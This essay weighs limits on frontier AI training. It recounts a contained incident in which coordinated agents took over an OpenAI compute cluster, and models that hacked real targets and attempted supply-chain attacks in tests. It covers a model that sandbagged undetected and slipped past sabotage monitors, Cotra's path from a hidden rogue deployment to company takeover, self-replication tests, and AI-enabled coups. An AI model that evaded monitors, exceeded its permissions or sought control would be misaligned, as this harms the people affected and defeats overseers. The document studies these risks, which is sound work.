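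This incident was contained. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, calls it the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony if a human had done them. It was not the only incident that summer. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's own hacking tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI says the agents targeted real people and organisations.

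METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, did most of this work, and that the team had no good protection if it held back or lied.

Some readers have objected that words like "cooperate" and "decide" treat software like a person. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that people can call it code if they like, but this code gained control of a cluster at OpenAI.

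### Why the worst case probably starts at the frontier

To keep control permanently, an AI system has to defeat the defences against it, including people who try to switch it off. Defenders can use any public model, and the richest can use something better. A public model should therefore fail, because its opponents are at least as well equipped, but a new frontier model might succeed because for some months nobody has anything stronger.

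Cotra adds that a frontier model also has the best starting position, because it runs inside an AI company with an enormous amount of computing power. A few employee passwords might be enough for it to use some of that power, whereas a public model that escapes from someone's office has to find its own chips. She expects that by the time public models can carry out something like the Hugging Face attack, frontier systems will be capable of something much worse.

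In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra describes how a contained incident could become an irreversible one. Agents first set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that run on the company's computers without its knowledge. They then tamper with the systems that should detect them. Meanwhile, the company keeps building stronger models and handing them more of its work, and the agents bring these models into the group. Eventually the group controls the company and the development of future models. By then, governments and armies may already depend on the company's models.

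Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to take the first of these steps, a rogue deployment, within about six months of her August post. She gives no date for the later steps, so her estimate doesn't conflict with one commenter's doubt that most ways of seizing power, such as a sudden robot coup, would be available so soon. The estimate is one person's judgement and assumes that capabilities keep improving extremely fast.

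Amodei worries that a group of agents as misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In September 2026, he put this 6 to 12 months away. People might still recover from it, unlike the takeover Cotra describes, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if models improve without better safeguards.

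### Many copies of a weaker model

Running many copies of a public model might make up for its weakness. If one attempt to break into a system has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance. July's incident suggests that numbers help, since METR found that the agents, which shared a message board, reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. Those agents were close to the best in the world, but using a shared message board doesn't require a frontier model.

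The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but copies of one model share its blind spots. If one copy can't find a way past a particular defence, the other 99 probably can't either. Each failed attempt may also warn the defenders. Copies help most with problems that divide into parts each copy can already solve, such as searching for exposed passwords.

Some defences still seem to be beyond any single model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which a model must find its own way into current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, did much better than the comparison model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any of the hardest ones. If Astra can't break into these systems, a crowd of weaker models probably can't either, though nobody seems to have tested this.

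### Poorly defended targets

The best-equipped defenders have better tools than attackers, but many others don't, and even a company full of engineers can lack them. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face fell back on GLM-5.2, a public model, to analyse the July attack because the safeguards of American frontier models got in its way.

Hugging Face was also unusually exposed because it runs other people's models and code as part of its service, which gives attackers many more ways in (commentator Martin Alderson, quoted in Willison, 2026). The break-in therefore doesn't show that agents could do the same to a bank. A small hospital may be an easier target than either, because it has few security staff and old software.

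To survive, a rogue system needs only enough badly defended computers to run on, and it can find plenty of those without getting past a bank's defenses. To make its position irreversible, it would also have to stop everyone else from removing it, including cloud companies, governments and AI developers with better models and far more chips. So an escaped public model could do a lot of damage and be very hard to eradicate without ever being in control. Patel compares removing misaligned agents once they are everywhere to getting rid of mosquitoes in Florida.

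### Public models without safeguards

OpenAI could stop its agents in July because it was running them. No developer can switch off a public model that a criminal is running, and the criminal may not want to. The argument for limiting frontier training mostly concerns systems that escape their developers' control by accident. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...*, a 2025 post, points out that people will also give up control on purpose, and predicts more experiments like ChaosGPT, whose creator told an AI agent in 2023 to destroy humanity.

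A system like that would last longer if it could copy itself. AISI tests the skills this would take, such as getting money and computing power, installing a copy there and keeping access to it. Models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. By then there was no evidence that any model had tried to replicate itself without being told to.

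AISI tests the component skills of self-replication separately, using simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers where it can, so a 60% success rate does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of copying itself in the real world. If replication took five steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. Even 8% is probably too high for the 2025 models, which AISI found were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

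A public model could also copy itself more easily than a private one, because it could download its weights instead of having to get past the developer's security to steal them. OpenAI's account of July describes no attempt by the agents to copy their own weights. An escaped copy of GLM-5.3 would still need several high-end chips, which an ordinary hijacked computer doesn't have.

People can improve public models after release. One commenter on the 2025 post cites a small open model that matched frontier models at high-school mathematics after about $4,500 of extra training. It was still poor at everything else, but someone could train a model the same way in the skills needed for replication.

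The post also asks why its readers should fear a rogue frontier model in one year and ignore a public model with the same abilities a year later. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, replied that by then far stronger AI systems would be working for the defenders. They would catch most terrorists and know how to limit the damage from the rest. He said he wasn't confident of this.

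His reply depends on the frontier continuing to advance. Under a training limit there would be no stronger systems, and public models would catch up with the best private ones. The limit would then be safe only if models at the limit could not cause an irreversible catastrophe. What happened in July is some evidence that they can't. Some of the most capable agents in the world ran for 11 days with reduced safeguards and almost no supervision, and OpenAI could still shut them down. But they were trying to fool a scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden from people if they had tried.

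### Frontier models are getting harder to watch

Developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. METR could reconstruct the agents' motives in July because it had this text for about 1,300 runs. If a model learns to keep incriminating plans out of its chain of thought, this monitoring stops working, and investigators may see only what the model did.

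OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In most of these tests, people pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the results show what it can do more than what it tends to do.

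On average, Astra also behaves better than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models such as Sol.

Both results can be right because the settings were so different. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be available by chance. Other models simulated everything Astra touched, so it could not harm anyone. A model may behave well in everyday work and still break the rules when it is stuck on a hard problem, which is also how the July incident started.

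Two models are too few to establish a trend. A developer could also train its next model to write out its reasoning more openly, and OpenAI says keeping this text useful for monitoring is a core goal of its research. But if greater capability makes models harder to monitor, people will understand the most dangerous models least.

### What a limit on the next models would prevent

A training limit would interrupt the sequence that Cotra describes. Today's agents may already be close to being able to hide a rogue deployment, but in her account the deployment grows because stronger models keep joining it. Without those models, the company's staff would have more time to find the deployment, and their detection tools would not fall further behind the agents.

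The limit would have to start before anyone builds a dangerous model. Amodei's 6 to 12 months would end between March and September 2027. If public models followed four to seven months later, as AISI found for hacking in mid-2026, they would reach the same ability between July 2027 and April 2028. A limit that bound everyone from January 2027 would come before all of these dates. One that began in late 2027 might come after a company had built the dangerous model. The company could lock that model away, but developers outside the agreement could still build and publish their own.

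The limit would also have to cover models that no one plans to release. The research model behind most of the July attack was for internal use only, so a rule that applied only to public releases would have missed it. Agents had also begun leaving messages for one another while OpenAI was still training models in May, and a capability threshold would have missed this if developers tested a model only at the end of training.

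Contained incidents would continue under limits on frontier training. Companies would probably use their spare chips to run more copies of existing models, which would give agents more chances to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI expects open-source models to match the July agents' abilities soon, and someone could then set up a similar group of agents on purpose.

Other measures would do more about these incidents. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. Companies can also isolate test machines properly, monitor every run, and give agents a safe way to report that a task is impossible. None of this requires limiting training, though developers racing each other may not take the time.

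A limit would also stop companies from building better-behaved successors, and Astra's improvement over Sol in everyday work suggests that this would be a real loss. Companies could make up for some of it by retraining existing models to behave better, if the agreement allowed that.

A limit on frontier training might make public models more useful for oversight. Patel hopes that independently developed models could expose a conspiracy among a frontier company's agents, because those models would be less likely to share the agents' goals. Cotra replied that open models would be far too weak to keep frontier systems in check. If frontier models stopped improving, that gap would close within months. But many public models were trained on the outputs of private ones, so they may be less independent than Patel hopes.

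## Whether public models can start a feedback loop in AI research

In Cotra's account of how an AI company could lose control, the company hands more and more of its work, including AI research, to its own models. A research feedback loop would form if AI systems did research that made the next systems better at research, and those systems did the same. Each generation could then arrive sooner than the last.

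Limits on training would lose much of their value if a public model could start a feedback loop in AI research. People outside an agreement could download the model, use it to do AI research and pass the level at which the signatories had stopped. If only a model that nobody has built yet could start the loop, limits on training could still prevent it.

### Assistance and self-improvement

AI already helps with AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%. This would become a loop only if the faster training produced an agent that found the next improvement more easily, and so on. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly requires the gains to continue across a sequence of systems that each help to produce the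 next.

People often use "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, where a model builds its successor unaided. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can run through a whole research organisation of agents, people, automated tests and computers, so it need not be a single program rewriting its own code. The paper counts the process as autonomous only if AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction.

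Full automation doesn't guarantee a loop either, because progress could still slow down if new ideas became harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. They ask whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing.

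### When growth speeds up

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Let A be software efficiency, so that A doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computation. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

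While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it, the number of researchers would be the number of copies running. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, so R would be proportional to A × C, where C is computing power. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two take about 10 and 9 months with β at 0.3, or about 14 and 16 months with β at 0.7.

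With λ = 0.5, someone with a tenth of the computing power starts out about 3.2 times slower, but their growth still speeds up if λ/β is above 1. Having few chips therefore does not rule out a feedback loop, though it can make one too slow to matter.

Economists can estimate λ/β from history. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, growth in effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which efficiency, staff and chips all roughly triple each year, which gives a ratio of about 1, the dividing line.

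The simple model also assumes that AI can do every research task. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology both increases the research each chip produces and reduces the share of tasks people have to do. Someone with more chips can run more copies of a public model such as GLM-5.3, but those copies can't do any task that GLM-5.3 can't. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times faster, however many copies handle the rest.

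AI may also improve only part of the process, which would cause a spurt of growth that then stops. If training consists of two steps that each use half the computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on the same step gains almost nothing. Other steps can improve only up to a fixed limit. For example, software that uses chips at 50% of their capacity can only become twice as efficient.

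### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI systems that do research need chips for experiments as well as for their own thinking. If every idea needs a large test run, a million of these systems will spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu study whether a feedback loop is possible using σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If σ is above 1, better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and a loop is possible whenever λ/β is above 1. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, and a loop is possible only if ideas get easier to find over time. They find that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have started a loop.

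Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, a measure of how easily staff and computing power can replace each other, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper compared with wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that companies can easily replace one with the other. But experiments grow along with frontier models, so a company needs more chips each year to run the same number of realistic tests. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

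These data can't settle the question. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Epoch AI has estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs used 10%. The two figures may measure different things, but Whitfill and Wu say their lower estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

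Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued against a bottleneck in 2025, on the grounds that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale predicts results at full scale, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But that is a one-off gain unless AI keeps getting better at predicting from small tests.

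Small tests may also miss the most useful improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the early stage of training improved by about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If some methods help only in very large runs, people with few chips can't discover or benefit from them.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find computing power harder to give up than colleagues. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had described computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important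 as other obstacles shrink.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether a loop has already begun. On the Epoch index, multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. With λ/β at 1, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made research about 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with Claude, which comes to about 9% per point over those 16 points, less than the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", although they seem to be getting stronger.

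The fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, which supports the conclusion, but the conclusion also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is rising. The same paper lists an estimate of tenfold growth a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that figure instead of threefold growth lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. The threshold rises again if research effort has been growing faster than the paper assumes. Such faster growth is likely, since OpenAI says the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

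OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. In mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' work.

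In November, a second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (2026) found that agents were completing more tasks without help. Between March and October, the share they completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, rather than better models. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks writing software to run models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, though some who worked on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas together with an agent.

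Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. An outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

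The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR thinks AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

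METR's result is evidence that AI assistance can greatly speed up a company's research, but it does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more cautions from METR. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's version of the index, which the Russian report also describes, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points, though the two figures cover different periods.

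Outsiders can't check much of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. He still thinks the findings are alarming. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

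A newer staff survey supports the same conclusion. By October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. At 15% a point, that doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model scored no more than about five points above Mythos 5. However, METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them casually and individual gains can differ from company-wide gains. In May, METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, including its small sample and question framing.

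### A hobbyist, a firm and a state

All these figures describe private models, some of which are not on sale. OpenAI's success rates allow a rough estimate for public models. If public models trail by four to seven months at research, as they do at hacking, the best ones in October might have completed between a quarter and a half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Epoch's index gives another estimate. At 9% a point, a model eight points behind the frontier gives about half the speed-up, so if the best private model made researchers four times as fast, a public one would make them about twice as fast. Both estimates assume that public models are as good at research as their general scores suggest, but they may be worse.

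If the best private models are not yet good enough to start a loop, public ones almost certainly aren't either. Still, it matters who could start one once a public model is good enough. Suppose a leading company uses 100,000 chips for AI research and doubles its software efficiency every 7.6 months, which is the same as tripling it each year. Three others have an equally good model, leave all their research to it, and start from the same efficiency. With λ = 0.5:

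| Who runs the model | Chips | Speed at the start | Time to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist | 5 | 141 times slower | 89 years |
| A well-funded firm | 1,000 | 10 times slower | 6 years |
| A state with large clusters | 50,000 | 1.4 times slower | 11 months |

The chip counts are illustrative, but no realistic number for a hobbyist would change the result. Five chips, about enough to run GLM-5.3, can also run small experiments, but a hobbyist who wants a more capable model will get one far sooner by downloading the next public model.

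A firm with 1,000 chips couldn't rely on its own loop either. It could use a public model to help its existing researchers, and it would learn from methods that others publish. It might catch up with the leaders faster this way, but it probably couldn't pass them, particularly if the most useful experiments need frontier-sized runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower, economic loop in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips, so a firm that sold a successful product could move up the table over time.

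Only the state has a serious chance. It would be almost as fast as the leader, and it could assign people to the tasks the model can't do. The main thing it might lack is know-how. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the cuts to METR's report by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A public model's weights don't include its developer's training software, test results or records of failed experiments. A capable model could rebuild some of this, but it would take time and chips.

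The danger therefore comes from a small number of large clusters, which inspectors under a training agreement can find much more easily than copies of a downloaded file. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would cover everyone except the hobbyist. A cap on training runs without the draft's chip monitoring and limits on algorithm research would be weaker. An agent that reduced the compute needed to run models would allow more copies on the same chips without any large training run, although some of these efficiency gains have a low limit.

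### One public lag after the threshold

Suppose a frontier model can do AI research unaided by November 2027, in line with thezvi's extrapolation. If public models follow four to seven months later, anyone could download one with the same ability between March and June 2028. Large states outside an agreement could then start a feedback loop, even if the leading companies had stopped training by then.

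The leader would keep advancing during the lag unless a limit stopped it. If its research went twice as fast as before, it would make as much progress in those four to seven months as it previously made in 8 to 14. So the gap would widen even as public models crossed the threshold, and the lead could give the company or its government a great deal of power.

The lag might also be longer than usual, because a company has a strong reason to keep its best research model to itself, and developers of open-weight models can't distil a model they can't query. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. But thieves might steal the weights, which would end the lag for whoever had them.

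As with loss of control, an agreement would therefore be most effective if it began before anyone reached the threshold. A later agreement would have to bind open-weight developers too, or control the chips that a feedback loop needs.

It will be hard to tell when the threshold is near, because AI takes over research gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier model by Davidson in which AI first does 1% of the work of building the next AI, then 2%, 5% and 50%. No single step stands out, though Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in only about three years. Government testers could look for the relevant skills, but the strength of the loop depends on facts that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish, among other things, how much of their research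 budget they spend on running AI agents, because there are currently no public data on this.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Some proposals would slow the loop directly by making companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. On 30 November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for any new model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. During those two weeks, its researchers may not use the model on work meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that they may still use it for safety and security, and that Anthropic calls the wait and its other new steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

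In the same essay, Amodei proposed that the law set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The legal wait would apply only to significantly more capable models from companies at or near the frontier. He said that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

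A wait costs a company little while its models are only slightly better than the ones they replace, because its researchers can carry on with the previous model. The cost rises with the strength of the loop:

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Time lost in a 14-day wait | Time lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
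| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

A waiting period is useful as a speed limit because it slows research most when research is accelerating fastest. If each model needed the previous one's help, a 14-day wait would also limit a company to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four. Anthropic's two-week wait would therefore barely restrict anyone today, and even in a fast loop it would leave room for a great deal of progress in a year.

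Companies would keep using their chips during a wait. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure research environments, and the computing power those models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, so the total barely changed. Researchers who had to wait would similarly move to an older model, and could get much of the same work done if it was nearly as good as the newer one.

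The exemption for safety work would be as hard to police as one for defensive models. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and a single experiment can make a model both easier to control and more useful. An inspector would have to judge what each project was for. Amodei also proposes embedded evaluators, who would work inside companies with much the same access as employees and might be able to make that judgment.

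Public models limit how long the wait can be and still be useful. If it lasted longer than the time public models take to catch up, a foreign laboratory could use an equally good model for AI research before the company could use its own. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the company would still have at least a month's use of its model first, by the shortest estimate of that time. A longer wait would make sense only if open-weight developers also had to observe it, and nobody could enforce it for a model whose weights were already public.

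## National or company lead and decisive strategic advantage

If American companies had to wait before using their new models and a foreign laboratory did not, the foreign laboratory could take the lead in AI research. The danger would depend on what a lead lets its holder do. In the worst case, the leader could dominate everyone else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this case a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor, which could be a state, a company or an AI system, has this advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve complete world domination. The definition covers only the ability to take over, so a government could have a decisive advantage and never use it, or try to use it and fail.

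### How large, in what and for how long

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's argument that a project gains a decisive strategic advantage when its capabilities are far enough ahead of everyone else's. The size of the gap depends on how fast AI improves, how quickly ideas spread, and whether a government regulates the leader or seizes its gains. Bostrom found that the leaders of past technology projects were usually a few months to a few years ahead. Public models trail the frontier by four to seven months, which is at the low end of that range.

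In a reply to the same summary, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could get far enough ahead, because new technologies usually spread and a small group with better tools still does less research than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. One commenter objected that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the world, because it could steal from others or target only their armies. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, so a government would be more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the other way round.

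A large country needs a much smaller jump. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would need to become only about three times as productive to match all other countries combined. Christiano has since agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

Economic output isn't the same as military dominance, though. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the leader may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can retaliate unless its enemy's AI helps find the submarines or stop the missiles.

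The lead also has to last long enough to use. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some readers of KatjaGrace's summary argued about whether that was a decisive advantage. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. It is therefore unclear whether four years without a rival were enough, even with a new kind of weapon.

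### Public models close to the frontier

Public models make a decisive advantage harder to get. When a developer publishes a model, every rival government gets it without spying, and so do opposition parties, newspapers and small countries. If the leader's best model is only a few months ahead of the public one, its opponents can plan, write software and look for flaws in their own computers with nearly the same tools. They could also join forces, as countries often do against a strong neighbour.

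This argument has three main gaps. One is that the leader may have a much better model than outsiders know about. Companies keep some finished models private, as METR found at Anthropic. In July, Anthropic warned that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. Public models could also fall further behind. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reported that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models private. Since then, however, Moonshot has published Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu has published GLM-5.3, so not all Chinese laboratories have done this yet.

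Another gap is computing power. If two countries have the same model, the one with more computing power can run more copies of it. Anthropic cites a study estimating that American companies would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the United States tightened its chip restrictions. The United States could then run about 11 AI programmers or military planners for each one that China ran.

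The third is everything that doesn't come with a model's weights. A citizen who downloads a model doesn't get drones, satellite pictures, police files or an army. Anthropic says that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Publishing such a model can therefore help a well-armed government more than it helps the people that government might attack.

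Public models probably limit what a private company can do more than they limit a large state. A company has no army and needs customers, electricity and the government's permission, while a large state has the chips and weapons that make a model more useful.

### A short lead when progress speeds up

Even a lead of a few months might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if AI made technology advance much faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued this for a future in which growth is gradual and shared by many projects, but everything happens 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

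He guessed that if the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, it would have had about a 90% chance of beating the rest of the world. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would give the same advantage. Technology companies often have leads of that length, so he put the chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

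He also explained how a project could keep its lead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined. The leader can use the discoveries it keeps secret in addition to the public ones, which every project can use. Kokotajlo expected AI companies to keep secrets better than whole economies had. Britain, for example, tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country.

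In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later explained that this argument had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. When two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, its followers speed up almost as much as it does, and its lead in time shrinks sharply. He still thinks that a lead of a few months to three years would probably be decisive in such a world, but he no longer believes that a leader could easily keep one.

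Suppose capability, meaning how much useful research or hacking a developer gets from each chip, doubles every four months. A leader four months ahead then has twice the capability of its nearest follower. If the leader starts a feedback loop in AI research that doubles its capability every month, its capability will double four times in the four months the follower needs to reach the level where the loop began. The leader will then have 16 times the follower's capability.

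| What the follower does | Its lag after four months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace with a leader that has no feedback loop | 4 months | 2 times |
| Reaches the start of the loop by itself | 4 months | 16 times |
| Learns the leader's methods at once and speeds up too | 1 month | 2 times |

If the follower reaches the loop by itself but has half the leader's chips, it falls further behind. Under the research model used earlier, the follower's capability would double every 1.4 months instead of every month. After another four months, the leader would be about 35 times as capable.

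The example makes AI research look simpler than it is, and 16 times the capability per chip does not mean 16 times as many tanks or missiles. The leader would still need factories, tests and trained soldiers, and it might have only a few months before the follower matched the models the leader started with. Cyberattacks and propaganda need much less new equipment, so a short lead is more dangerous there.

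The example also shows why public models give only limited protection. A follower that downloads one can reach the start of the loop one public lag after the leader, but without the leader's research methods. A public lag that is safe while capability doubles every four months could therefore be dangerous once it doubles every month.

### Seizing power inside a country

Kokotajlo thought a company with a big lead would be more likely to take control of the American government from within than to fight a war against the United States. It would use lobbying, activism and some underhanded tactics. Small groups have often gained control of much larger ones this way. The company's own AI systems might already have taken control of the company by then.

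*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed many supporters, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. The paper identifies three ways AI could remove that obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems that seem to serve their customers but are secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass every test and then take part in a coup. And a small group with exclusive access to the best models could use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers until it was strong enough to take over.

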